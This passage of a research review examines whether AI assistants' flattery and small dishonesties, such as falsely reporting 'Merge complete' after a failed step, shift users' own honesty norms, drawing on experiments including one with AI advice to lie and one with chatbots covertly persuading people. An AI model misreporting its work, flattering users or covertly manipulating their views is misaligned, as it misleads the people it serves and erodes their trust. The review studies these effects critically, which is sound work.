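Students who saw nothing took about 5 units more on average than in the first round, which was not a significant change. Those who saw only the others' choices took about 22 units more. Those who also saw the baseball answers took 7.5 units more, and this group did not differ significantly from the group that saw nothing after adjusting for students' characteristics.

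Bicchieri and colleagues found that, among students who saw only choices, examples of taking affected what a student did next but examples of giving did not. For each unit that the rest of the group took on average, a student took about 0.24 units more in the next round, or gave that much less. If the others took 50 units, for example, she took 12 more or gave 12 less. In a mixed group, behaviour therefore gets steadily worse.

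With the baseball answers on the screen, the response to a unit taken was half as large, at 0.12, and each unit given now led to about 0.20 units more giving. The two responses no longer differed significantly in size and roughly cancelled out.

Bicchieri and colleagues explain the asymmetry by self-interest. Students gain money by taking and lose it by giving, so a student who sees others do both can use the takers as an excuse and ignore the givers. If she feels that she belongs to the group, she also wants to fit in, even at some cost. The same could apply to small dishonesties, which usually spare the speaker something. Saying "Merge complete", for example, avoids the awkwardness of admitting that the duplicates are still in the donor list. An employee who sees some colleagues admit their failures and others gloss over them has a reason to learn only from the second group.

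Seeing others take may also have changed what the students thought was acceptable. In a separate experiment with 174 students, the researchers found evidence that repeated examples of taking make it seem less inappropriate. If so, the asymmetry would affect the norm itself as well as whether people follow it.

The finding about social proximity is less secure than the finding about decline. Bicchieri and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control condition in which the "correct" and "incorrect" labels were random, so the extra line on the screen may itself have had an effect. Only about 27% of the students knew the baseball answer, so most of the groups whose members matched had nothing in common except not knowing it. It is surprising that this would be enough to make people follow good examples. However, taking did increase more in groups that split evenly on the question (12.5 units)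 than in groups where at least three quarters gave the same kind of answer (about 5 or 6). The stakes were also low, because the researchers paid only one student per session, for one round.

### Whose conduct counts

Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2009), in *Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior*, reported that seeing someone cheat can make others cheat more or less, depending on who the cheat is. They gave 141 students at Carnegie Mellon University five minutes to find pairs of numbers that add up to 10 in 20 grids, for 50 cents a grid. Nobody could finish in that time. In three of the four conditions, students counted their own correct answers, shredded the worksheet and paid themselves from an envelope, so they could overclaim without being caught. In two of these, an actor stood up after about a minute, announced that he had solved everything, and left with the full payment. He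 wore either a plain T-shirt, to pass for a fellow student, or a T-shirt from the University of Pittsburgh, across town.

Nine of 37 students (24.3%) claimed to have solved all 20 grids when the actor wore a plain shirt and passed for one of their own, compared with 1 of 28 (3.6%) when he wore the Pittsburgh shirt. Students who could cheat but saw no actor claimed fewer grids on average than the first group and more than the second. The actor went unpunished in both shirts, so the difference between the two groups can't come from students learning that cheating was safe.

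This result deserves less weight than its fame suggests. The experiment had only 12 sessions across four conditions, and everyone in a session saw the same performance, so each shirt appeared in only a few sessions. No one seems to have published a direct replication. The PubMed record of *Contagion and differentiation in unethical behavior* had no retraction notice in March 2026, but Gino and Ariely also co-wrote a paper on whether signing a form at the top makes people more honest (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012). The journal has retracted that paper, and a 2020 replication failed.

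In a second experiment in the 2009 paper, the actor only asked aloud whether it was OK to cheat, and cheating went down. Gino and colleagues thought his question had drawn the students' attention to their own standards, but this explanation relied partly on earlier work by Mazar, Amir and Ariely in which a reminder of the Ten Commandments stopped people from cheating. Verschuere et al. repeated that earlier experiment in a registered replication, for which researchers fix the methods in advance. People who had the chance to cheat claimed to have solved an average of 0.11 more grids after the moral reminder than after a neutral one, a difference consistent with no effect.

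The main finding has some independent support. Vives, Cikara and FeldmanHall (2021), in *Following Your Group or Your Morals*, reported the same pattern: immoral behaviour spread within a group, while examples from an out-group (a group people don't belong to) buffered against it. Goldring and Heiphetz (2020), in *Sensitivity to Ingroup and Outgroup Norms*, found a similar difference in moral judgment. In their first study, participants read about invented groups and behaviours and predicted what a member of one group would think. They expected her to regard a behaviour as more moral if it was common in her own group, and expected its frequency in the other group to make no difference. When people gave their own judgments of real health behaviours in different racial groups, a behaviour's frequency in the out-group did affect their answers, but significantly less than its frequency in their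 own group.

These findings seem to conflict with the charity experiment, where a sign of closeness halved the response to bad examples. Here, the plain T-shirt made a bad example more powerful. The most likely reason is that the anonymous students in the charity experiment all knew they went to the same university, so they were not an out-group. Even without the baseball answers, they were closer to each other than a Carnegie Mellon student is to someone in a Pittsburgh shirt. If so, people follow the bad examples of anyone who isn't marked as an outsider, but need a stronger sense of belonging before they follow good ones.

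None of these experiments addresses whether users would treat an assistant as an anonymous peer, a member of their own group or an outsider. An outsider's example could influence them less than a colleague's, have no effect, or even make the behaviour seem less acceptable.

### From one norm to another

In most of these experiments, people saw someone break a norm and then had the chance to break the same one. Norm drift would often involve different acts. For example, an assistant might flatter a fundraiser, who then rounds up a finding for a donor. Goerg, Himmler and König (2024) tested whether breaches spread from one norm to another in their working paper *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers*.

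The researchers used a variant of the die-roll task. In the usual version, people roll a die in private and earn the number they report, so lying shows only in the group's average. In this version, a computer screen showed six dice with one marked, and participants were supposed to report the marked number, so the researchers could see every lie. Later participants saw how one earlier player, a stranger, had reported. Some then did the dice task themselves. Others had to indicate which half of a screen held more dots, although the wrong answer often paid more. A third group walked a figure past five red lights, with instructions to wait at each one although waiting cost them money. A separate panel rated the dots rule as more similar to the dice rule than the lights rule was. In a second study, participants did the dice task before the lights task. In the dice task, they either chose what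 to report or had to confirm the correct number.

| Task | Rule broken after seeing an honest report | Rule broken after seeing a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | 64% | 84% |
| Dots | 52% | 72% |
| Red lights | 55% | 61% (difference not significant) |
| Red lights, after a free choice in the dice task | 61% | 79% |
| Red lights, after a forced honest report in the dice task | 71% | 71% |

Goerg and colleagues conclude that breaches spread easily to similar norms, but spread to dissimilar ones only when people have first broken the original norm themselves. The spread from dice to dots is well supported. The evidence for differences between the rows is weaker because each cell contains at most about 50 people. For example, the gap between the 6-point and 18-point effects on the red lights could easily be chance. The last row also starts from an unusually high rate of rule-breaking, which leaves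 less room for an increase.

To explain the spread, they suppose that people value an action for the money it brings and for how appropriate others consider it:

value = β × payoff + φ × appropriateness rating

The ratio φ/β is then the value in euros that someone places on one step of the four-point appropriateness scale. When people saw a lie instead of an honest report, this ratio fell by 46% in the dice task (from 0.95 to 0.51), by 13% for the dots and by 3% for the red lights, though none of these changes is significant at the usual 5% level. On this account, people who see a lie still regard lying as wrong but care less about it. Their view of what is wrong may have changed instead, and the data can't show which happened, because the appropriateness ratings came from other people, who had not seen anybody lie.

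In the third study, set in a workplace, Goerg and colleagues hired 99 people to enter library books into a database for two and a half hours, and left a bin with 20 pens on the desk. For the first 25 minutes, about half of them worked on texts about celebrities who had evaded tax or been accused of it, and the rest worked on material that did not mention tax evasion. Of the 49 in the first group, 14 took at least one pen home, compared with 1 of the 50 others. The two groups entered about the same number of books. A separate panel had rated theft as more similar to tax evasion than laziness at work is, so the results fit the idea that breaches of one norm spread to similar norms. But only 15 people took pens, and some of them may have resented rich tax evaders and felt they deserved a pen.

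Flattery and rounding up a finding both involve truthful reporting, like the dice and the dots, so a user whose assistant flatters her might become more willing to round up a finding. Nobody has measured how similar people consider the two, although a panel like the one that rated the dice and the dots could do so quickly. The study with the free choice suggests another way dishonesty might spread. A fundraiser who sends out the assistant's rounded-up summary under her own name has rounded up the finding herself, and may find it easier to do so again without help.

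Garrett, Lazzaro, Ariely and Sharot reported in 2016 that people's small self-serving lies grow when they have repeated chances to lie. Goerg and colleagues describe the study as also finding that the amygdala, a brain region usually associated with emotion, responded less to the dishonesty over time. Because the study concerns a person's own lies, it could help explain how the fundraiser's rounding-up gets worse once she has started, but not how an assistant's conduct would lead her to start.

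Repetition can also dull people's reactions to other people's wrongdoing. Effron and Raj (2019), in *Misinformation and Morality*, found that people thought it less unethical to publish and share a fake-news headline they had seen before. A 2025 replication confirmed the effect, and Vanderbilt University (2023) describes a similar effect for repeated headlines about corporate wrongdoing. People in these studies saw the same item again, whereas a user of an AI assistant sees a new compliment or overstatement each time. It isn't known whether seeing many examples of one kind of act has the same effect.

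### A simple model of source weight

The experiments suggest that people count what others do as evidence and give some sources more weight than others. A simple model shows how much depends on that weight. Suppose a user's belief about how often people are dishonest in small ways is worth a + b past observations of people, a of them dishonest. She then makes k observations of a new source that is dishonest at rate q, and counts each of them as w observations of a person, where w is the source weight. Her belief becomes:

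(a + wkq) / (a + b + wk)

The top of the fraction counts dishonest acts and the bottom counts all acts, with those from the new source scaled down by w. For example, a user whose belief is worth 100 observations, 30 of them dishonest (a = 30, b = 70), reads 1,000 replies from an assistant, half of them dishonest in some small way (k = 1,000, q = 0.5). The table shows what she then believes about people, alongside the belief of a newcomer with only 10 observations, 3 of them dishonest.

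| Source weight w | Belief worth 100 observations | Belief worth 10 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.01 | 31.8% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 48.2% |
| 1 | 48.2% | 49.8% |

The numbers are illustrative. Researchers can estimate k and q from usage records, and could estimate a and b by asking people what they believe and how sure they are. The value of w is unknown, and it determines how quickly the user's belief moves towards the assistant's rate. The belief keeps moving as long as w is above zero. At ten replies a day, a user with a w of 0.1 goes from 30% to 40% in 100 days, while a user with a w of 0.01 takes nearly three years.

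In the model, a dishonest reply counts as honest if the user doesn't notice the dishonesty. If she spots only one in five dishonest replies, q is 0.1 for her instead of 0.5, and with a w of 0.1 her belief falls from 30% to 20%. Flattery that she takes at face value would make her think people are more honest than she did before. An assistant that really was more honest than her colleagues would change her belief in the same way, although the charity experiment gives some reason to doubt that her conduct would improve too.

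The model also assumes that every observation counts equally and that the user never forgets one. The students in the charity experiment responded almost entirely to what others had done in the latest round. If beliefs about honesty fade as quickly, an assistant's effect would depend on its share of the user's recent experience and would wear off when she stopped using it. People may also learn less from each repetition when it comes from the same source. Watching one colleague exaggerate a thousand times mostly shows what that colleague is like, and a thousand replies from one assistant may mostly show what that assistant is like.

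Norm drift also involves more than a change in how common the user thinks a behavior is. In Deutchman and colleagues' studies, people who read the 80% figure and people who read the 20% figure differed by about 24 to 30 points in their ratings of approval, 1 to 6 points in their own moral views, and 4 to 9 points in their intentions. If these effects are proportional, the 10-point rise that the model gives for a w of 0.1 would raise perceived approval by 4 or 5 points on a 100-point scale. It would shift the user's own moral view by about 1 point at most and her intentions by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

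## Whether people treat an assistant as evidence of what people do

If a colleague rounds up a finding, the fundraiser learns a little about how people write such sentences. It is less clear what she learns when an assistant does it. She might conclude nothing about people, since a chatbot isn't a person. Or she might reason that the model learned to write from a vast amount of human text, so its writing probably reflects how most people write.

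Before running an experiment on dishonest advice, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) considered in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* whether advice from a person or from a language model would be the stronger signal of what people do. A person's advice could be stronger because norms arise from human behaviour. But people who know how much human writing goes into a language model could take its advice as representing most people rather than one person. Leib and colleagues also thought the source might not matter, because people who want to break a rule for money mainly need a justification, which a machine can also supply.

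An assistant's source weight is zero if only people count as evidence about people, but it could be above one if an assistant counts as a summary of many people.

An assistant's behavior is poor evidence of how people flatter. Models openly disapprove much less often than people do, so a user who assumed the assistant was typical would think people are more indulgent than they are. She would be less wrong about overstated findings, which are also common in the media. But people can treat an assistant as evidence without asking whether they should, so finding out whether they do takes experiments.

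### Advice to lie

Leib and colleagues paid 367 people to write advice for someone about to do a die-roll task. Some writers could earn a bonus if their reader reported the roll honestly, and others if the reader reported a six. The researchers then gave GPT-J, an open-source language model from 2021, extra training on these texts so that it would write similar advice. They drew 20 texts promoting honesty and 20 promoting reports of a six from the human writers, and the same number from GPT-J, using only texts that independent coders found clear and coherent.

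In the main experiment, 1,817 people did the die-roll task, with a one in ten chance of being paid 50 pence for each point they reported. All but one group read advice first. Some readers knew whether a person or an AI had written it, and others knew only that the two were equally likely. The table shows the average report when readers didn't know the source.

| | AI advice | Human advice |
|---|---|---|
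| Advice to be honest | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| Advice to lie | 4.59 | 4.58 |

Honest reports would average 3.5, and people who read no advice averaged 3.98. Advice to lie more than doubled the average exaggeration, from about 0.5 points to 1.1, while advice to be honest had no detectable effect. When the researchers later asked these readers to guess who had written their advice, 401 of 803 guessed correctly, no better than chance. Knowing the source made no difference. People who knew that an AI had advised them to lie reported 4.61 on average.

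After reporting, participants rated from 0 to 100 how common and how appropriate it was to report a higher number than one had rolled. Among those who knew the source of their advice, the average rating for commonness was 76.0 after dishonest advice and 66.7 after honest advice. The average for appropriateness was 33.9 after dishonest advice and 26.0 after honest advice. People who had read no advice gave commonness an average rating of 66.0, so dishonest advice raised the rating and honest advice barely changed it. The students in Bicchieri and colleagues' charity experiment also responded to bad examples but not to good ones, at least when they knew nothing else about each other.

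Leib and colleagues found no significant difference between AI and human advisers in how much they shifted these beliefs. For commonness, the estimated difference was a quarter of a point, and the data are compatible with anything from about 6 points in one direction to 7 in the other. The average effect was 9.3 points, so AI advice could have had anywhere from roughly half to roughly twice the effect of human advice. This is good evidence against a source weight of zero for this kind of advice, and it makes a weight of one tenth unlikely.

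One reason not to apply the result to everyday use of assistants is that the readers who knew their advice came from an AI also knew that the researchers had trained it on advice from other participants. This gave them an explicit reason to see the AI's advice as a summary of what people in their own position advised. People using ChatGPT at work aren't told anything like that.

The order of the questions is another problem. Participants rated how common lying was after reporting their own roll, and someone who has just falsely claimed a six has a motive to say that most people would do the same. Because the advice was randomly assigned, it must have caused the difference in ratings, but it may have done so by first causing people to lie, in which case the ratings partly reflect a wish to excuse their own lies.

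Changed beliefs also seem to account for at most about a third of the effect of dishonest AI advice on lying, and less if some of those beliefs were excuses. When Leib and colleagues adjusted for participants' beliefs about norms, how justifiable they thought lying was, and how much responsibility they assigned to the adviser, the effect fell from 0.59 points to 0.40. People who read dishonest advice also reported slightly more guilt than people who read none (11.1 against 8.2 out of 100, just short of significance), which suggests they hadn't stopped thinking of lying as wrong.

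The researchers also tested mixed advice, which is closer to how assistants behave in daily life. In these extra groups, they used advice from writers whose pay rose with the reader's report, and trained GPT-J on it. Of the 20 AI texts they used, 11 encouraged lying and the rest encouraged honesty. Readers who knew the source still reported 4.56 on average, nearly as much as after purely dishonest advice. Readers who didn't know it reported 4.25, not significantly more than the group without advice. The gap between those two averages shows how much such figures vary by chance.

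### From advice to example

An assistant that reports "Merge complete" after a failed step isn't giving advice. To learn from it, the fundraiser would have to notice that the step had failed and then treat the false report as evidence about people. Readers of Leib and colleagues' advice didn't need to do either, because the advice was already about what a person should do.

Advice also gives permission more directly than an example does. The readers took most of the responsibility for their reports but assigned some to the adviser, whether it was a person or an AI. The false message also misled the fundraiser herself, and she may be annoyed by it, which could make her less inclined to mislead someone else.

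*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* tested something closer to learning from a machine's example. Participants judged whether a group of 12 faces was more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI trained to be biased on this task and could change their own. They changed it in about 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed and almost never where it agreed, and their own judgments became more biased over time. The AI gave no advice or argument, but participants had been told that it was trained for the task, so they had reason to think it might be right about the faces. Similarly, a user may simply believe an assistant's praise of her draft.

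### Groups of machines

People learn most norms by seeing several others do the same thing. In *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, Feng, Song and colleagues (2025) had 29 people each chat online with five AI agents about donating to the charity Save the Children. For about half of the participants, the agents' profiles matched their own ethnicity, gender, age and occupation, and for the rest the profiles differed. Before and after the chat, participants chose how much of their $5 payment to donate.

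Average donations rose from $0.23 to $1.04 with similar agents and from $0.16 to $0.38 with dissimilar ones, although the second increase was only marginally significant. People with similar agents also rated donating as more common (6.21 against 5.31) and more approved of by others (6.50 against 5.35). One of them explained, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same." This resembles Gino and colleagues' T-shirt experiment, where a cheat from the same university influenced participants more than one from across town.

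The study can't show how much the agents changed anyone's beliefs about people. It had no group that chatted without agents, so part of the increase could come from spending time thinking about children in need. The agents also argued for donating, so they were advisers as well as examples. The questions about norms were about what was common within the group. A participant could truthfully answer that donating was very common there, because five agents had just said they would donate, without changing their beliefs about people in general. Any study of source weight has to ask separately about the group and about people in general.

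Adults in an earlier experiment did not conform to a group of robots. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) repeated a classic test by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people say aloud which of three lines is as long as a fourth. The answer is easy to see, but on 12 of the 18 trials the other members of the group, who are working with the researchers, all give the same wrong answer first. Of 60 adults, 20 did the task alone, 20 with three people and 20 with three humanoid robots, each 58 centimetres tall. The human group made adults significantly less accurate on the trials with wrong answers, and 83% of the mistakes matched the group's answer, but the robots had no detectable effect.

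Children were more susceptible. Vollmer and colleagues tested 43 children aged seven to nine, either alone or with the robots. Those with robots did worse on the same trials, and 74% of their mistakes matched the robots' answer. The study had no group of child actors for comparison, because children are hard to train for that role, so it isn't known whether the robots influenced children as much as other children would have. The children may also have deferred to the adult experimenter, who had introduced the robots.

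Asch's test mainly measures the wish not to stand out, since people who repeat a group's visibly wrong answer usually don't believe it. An adult who isn't embarrassed to contradict a small robot could still treat a machine's behaviour as information when the right answer is unclear. Vollmer and colleagues cite an experiment by Brandstetter and colleagues that also tested lines that were hard to compare, and robots didn't influence adults there either. But a newcomer judging an office's manners has no independent check comparable to the eyesight people can use to judge lines.

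### Whether people respond to computers as they do to people

Vollmer and colleagues presented their result as a challenge to an influential theory, "computers are social actors", which Clifford Nass and others proposed in the 1990s. The theory says that people automatically apply social rules to computers because the human brain evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially, so it responds to anything that behaves socially as if it were alive. *Talking body* lists some early findings that people rated a computer more highly when it was labelled as a teammate and preferred computers that flattered them. If the theory were true of everyone, as its proponents held, there would be good reason to expect people to learn norms from assistants much as they do from each other.

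One of the founding experiments, from 1994, studied a small dishonesty. A computer tutored students, tested them and praised its own teaching. The students then rated it, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room, with 10 students in each group. Those who answered on the same computer gave higher ratings (5.6 against 4.5), as if they were being polite to it.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated this experiment with 132 people and found no difference, with both groups averaging 5.7. Her explanation is that social responses to a technology fade when it stops being new. In the early 1990s, even daily users had mostly used computers for email and word processing, so a computer that taught and praised them was new. She suggests that social responses to chatbots and robots could fade in the same way.

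The original result may also have been a fluke, since samples of 10 often produce large differences by chance. Heyselaar suggests that participants may have been polite in both rooms because people now assume that computers share data.

The experiment is also a weak guide to AI assistants, because the computer in it was meant to seem as little like a person as possible. It called itself "this computer" and never "I". *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should still hold for chatbots, which are newer and give much richer social cues. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* offers some support for this. It repeated a 2019 study of chatbots that write in a conversational, human tone, and found that the tone still made people feel more as if somebody was there, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original.

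Evidence about robots points the other way. In *One size fits all?*, people treated robots less considerately than they treat other people, even after the researchers had adapted the task to suit robots. Petisca, Esteves and Paiva (2019), in *Cheating with robots*, tested whether a robot's presence affects cheating. They had 72 people guess which side of a virtual die would show the higher number and report their guess only after seeing the result. People who were alone claimed to have guessed right in 59% of throws, those next to a silent, watching robot in 53%, and those whose robot gave instructions in 58%. The rate was significantly above the 50% expected by chance in every group except the one with the silent robot, and Petisca and colleagues conclude that this robot inhibited cheating. But the three groups didn't differ significantly from one another, so the study doesn't establish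 that either robot affected cheating.

People may also develop separate habits for machines. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* reviews recent extensions of the theory, which hold that frequent users gradually replace the human scripts they started with with "human-media" scripts. An office worker might learn to thank colleagues but not chatbots, and to read little into a chatbot's "Excellent work". If so, an assistant's source weight would fall as users gained experience, and experiments with first-time users would overestimate it for experienced users.

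### Changing views without a belief about others

People might relax their own standards without concluding anything about what others do. Two recent lines of research show that AI models can change people's opinions in this more direct way.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues had 53 people in Hong Kong rate the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and had hidden instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise those below 5. In the other four, it discussed a neutral topic, such as cats and dogs. Participants rated the act again after each conversation, and 47 of them rated the acts a third time about two weeks later.

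| Acts | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed, first rated above 5 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Discussed, first rated below 5 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Not discussed | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The middle row covers only the 26 people who had rated at least one such act below 5 and completed all three ratings. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings also tend to drift there on their own, an effect called regression to the mean. A very high rating partly reflects chance, such as a bad mood, so the next one will probably be lower anyway. The bottom row doesn't rule this out, because it averages high and low ratings, whose drifts would cancel.

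Teng and colleagues therefore split the undiscussed acts into those first rated above and below 5. Neither group's ratings changed significantly in the few minutes between the first two ratings, while those of the discussed acts did, which is good evidence that the conversations had an immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, the ratings of the undiscussed acts that had started high fell significantly (p = 0.005), while those of the discussed acts stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the later fall in the undiscussed acts' ratings also narrowed the gap that the chatbot had opened. Their check doesn't compare how much the discussed and undiscussed acts changed from the first rating to the last, which would show how much of the gap was left.

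Participants who had come to see an act as less immoral did not reliably want a lighter penalty for it. If people's views on small dishonesties changed in the same way, colleagues might keep objecting to padded reports even after coming to see the padding as slightly less wrong.

Assistants can change opinions without any discussion. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about contested public issues while an AI model suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved towards that side, by about 0.5 points on a five-point scale according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important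 topics* reports that the 1,097 people in the second experiment had given their opinions weeks before writing, and that even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted.

The work extends a project by Maurice Jakesch. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes his experiment, in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

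Suggested wording can change how people treat a third person. UChicago Data Science Institute's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes an experiment in which people evaluated job applications from "Jennifer" and "John" with help from an AI writing assistant. People offered Jennifer a significantly lower salary than John when the suggested words were neutral or stressed warmth. Most of the gap disappeared when the words stressed analytical skill and confidence. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, character descriptions written by ChatGPT moved people's choices of traits for men and women towards or away from stereotypes, depending on the descriptions.

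These experiments make it more plausible that an assistant's overstated summaries could change how a user writes without changing her beliefs about other people. But the researchers changed what the AI said about a topic or person and measured opinions about that same topic or person. None of the experiments measured whether a user's general standard of honesty changes.

### Discounting, alertness and contrast

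Some evidence suggests that people discount what comes from an AI. *Me vs. the machine?* gave all participants the same ChatGPT-written advice but told some of them that another online worker had written it. Those who knew the real source rated the advice as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic, and were less inclined to recommend following it.

This can be reconciled with the die-roll experiment, where people followed AI advice as readily as human advice, because people can have a low opinion of advice and still use it as an excuse, especially when following it pays. Leib and colleagues mention a survey in which only 8% of people said they would trust mortgage advice from an AI, and point out that such statements may not predict behaviour. Asking users whether they take assistants seriously is therefore a poor way to estimate source weight in norm drift.

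Knowing that flattery is false doesn't necessarily stop it from working. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a 1997 experiment by B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass in which people played a guessing game with a computer. Some were told repeatedly and plainly that the computer's praise had nothing to do with how well they were doing. Compared with people who got neutral feedback, they still felt better about themselves, rated their own performance higher and thought the computer was more competent. The experiment would be worth repeating with people who use assistants every day, because computers were new to people then and another well-known finding by Nass has failed to replicate.

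In the autocomplete experiments, telling participants about the AI's bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the shift in their attitudes either, which surprised Williams-Ceci, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced. Requarth also describes a study in which people used ChatGPT to answer law school admission questions. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and less accurate in judging how well they had done.

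People might learn from daily use what they don't learn from a single warning. The Reddit user in Noshin and colleagues' study who skips an assistant's compliments has clearly learned to discount them, but it's less clear how this affects what he thinks about people. If he has learned to recognise the stock phrases of flattery, he may start to notice them in his colleagues' emails. He would then think flattery more common among people than he used to, which is the change in his descriptive norm that norm drift predicts. He might also dislike flattery more, in which case his own standard would have moved in the opposite direction.

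An assistant's flattery could also put people off flattering each other, as the cheat in the rival university's T-shirt seemed to put Gino and colleagues' students off cheating. If users regard assistants as outsiders, they might come to associate gushing praise with chatbots and avoid it when they want to sound sincere. None of the experiments with AI advisers, agents or robots found such a reversal, but they weren't designed to look for one. It was most likely to appear in Leib and colleagues' experiment, because the participants knew that a machine was telling them to lie, yet they lied more.

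## How users treat other people after talking to an assistant

In Leib and colleagues' research, participants lied after reading advice to lie, but few people get such advice from the assistant they use at work. Other researchers have studied more ordinary contact with an AI, such as writing a caption with one or playing a game against one, and then measured how people treated someone who hadn't been involved.

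### Norm leakage

Gu and colleagues give the fullest account of how such effects could arise. Their hypothesis, norm leakage, is that habits people practise on assistants carry over to other people. This is the reverse of the "computers are social actors" theory. Users get an immediate answer even to a curt command and don't have to give anything in return, so they find that they can leave out the courtesies. Someone who does this dozens of times a day may start to do it with everyone. Gu and colleagues compare this to earlier findings of spillover, such as that people who recycle at work are more likely to recycle at home. One explanation for such findings is that people infer their own attitudes from their past behaviour.

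In this account, sycophancy makes the leakage worse. A user whose blunt or self-serving prompts always get approval may come to expect capable partners never to object. A colleague who asks her to justify a request could then seem difficult.

Gu and colleagues predict changes in politeness, directness, reciprocity and the way people judge each other, but not in honesty. Politeness and honesty could even change in opposite directions. For example, someone who stops softening her messages to colleagues will probably also give them fewer empty compliments.

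The hypothesis may also be wrong. Gu and colleagues say it is unclear how long the effects last or how large they are in the real world. They also accept that curt habits may stay confined to machines, that some people practise patience with assistants, and that messaging apps already encourage brevity. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* also questions whether behaviour towards AI assistants affects behaviour towards people.

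When people treat others worse after using an AI, there are at least five possible explanations.

| Explanation | What changes in the user | Measurement that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Norm learning | Her belief about what people commonly do or accept | Questions about other people's conduct |
| Mood | Her feelings for a short time | A mood questionnaire, and a second test after a break |
| Self-justification | Her view of her own behaviour | Her rating of the same behaviour in someone else |
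| Habit | What she does without thinking about it | Repeated tests as she gets more practice |
| Moral distance | How much she cares about the other person, or how responsible she feels for the result | Ratings of empathy, blame and responsibility |

Only norm learning, or some other change in the user's general standard, would be evidence of norm drift.

### Harsher judgments of a stranger's work

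The best-controlled evidence for spillover comes from *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024). Across two experiments, 1,261 people each had two and a half minutes to work with a chat partner on a funny caption for a photo. The ten best captions could win $25. Some participants believed that their partner was an AI, and others believed that it was a person called Alex. The partner was always GPT-4, with slightly different instructions to make "Alex" sound human. Participants then rated the caption "Im bearly full!", supposedly written by another participant called "Taylor".

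People who thought they had worked with an AI rated Taylor's caption lower (d = 0.24). In the second experiment, each participant gave one rating that Taylor would see and one that only the researchers would see. The AI group was harsher in both the public rating (d = 0.24) and the private one (d = 0.21). Tey and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. Funnier captions did not explain the difference, since 946 other people rated the captions from the two groups about equally. The AI group was also no more likely to suspect that Taylor was a bot.

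Habit is a more likely explanation for this than norm learning, because the partner behaved in much the same way in both groups and never judged anyone's work, so participants had no harshness to copy. People who thought they were talking to an AI were more demanding, by about half a standard deviation, and treated their partner more as a tool. They may have kept this attitude when they rated Taylor's caption. But they also expressed less positive feeling during the chat, so they may have been in a slightly worse mood. To help separate these two explanations, researchers could ask participants about their mood before the rating and have some of them rate the caption a few hours later.

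Two details don't fit norm leakage well. Participants were no less polite to the supposed AI than to the supposed human, although politeness is one of the first things Gu and colleagues would expect people to drop. The effect also didn't depend on people's experience with chatbots, so there is no sign that it builds up with use.

The second experiment had a different purpose, but it includes a rough measure of flattery. Someone who gives Taylor a higher mark in public than in private is telling a white lie. Thinking they had worked with an AI led participants to lower both marks by similar amounts, which suggests that they thought less of the caption but flattered Taylor just as much.

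### Cooperation after a selfish machine

Tey and colleagues varied only what people believed about their partner. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, also varied how the partner behaved. Across two experiments, 4,171 people played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The partner was a simple program, which the researchers described to some participants as a bot and to others as a person. It always cooperated, always defected, chose at random, or copied the participant's last move. Participants then played ten rounds with a real person.

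People who had played with a "bot" cooperated less with their new human partner, whatever the bot had done. In the second experiment, their odds of cooperating in a given round were 26% lower. The drop was larger in the first experiment, but people who had played with a bot in that experiment were also more suspicious that their human partner wasn't real. Those in the second experiment were not generally more suspicious.

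The program's conduct in the first game also affected how people played the second. People whose partner had always defected started out much like those whose partner had played at random, but by the third or fourth round they were cooperating less. People who had faced a cooperative partner cooperated more. These effects didn't differ detectably between supposed bots and supposed humans.

That last result matters for source weight because a machine's selfishness seems to have influenced people in this game about as much as a person's did, although nobody had advised them to be selfish. However, the participants had themselves lost money to the machine, which probably affects people more than watching it treat someone else badly. Finding no difference between bots and humans also doesn't prove that they had equal influence.

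In the second experiment, the benefit of a cooperative first partner had disappeared by about the middle of the second game, while the harm from a selfish one lasted. Students in Bicchieri and colleagues' charity experiment also followed bad examples more than good ones. The benefit of a cooperative partner didn't fade in Harrell and Traeger's first experiment, but they had matched people whose first partners had behaved the same way, so two players with good experiences could keep each other cooperating.

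Moral distance explains at least part of the effect of the "bot" label. Before the first game, people who expected to play a bot reported less empathy for their partner. The label reduced the odds of cooperating with the next person by 26%, or by 18% after Harrell and Traeger adjusted for this difference in empathy.

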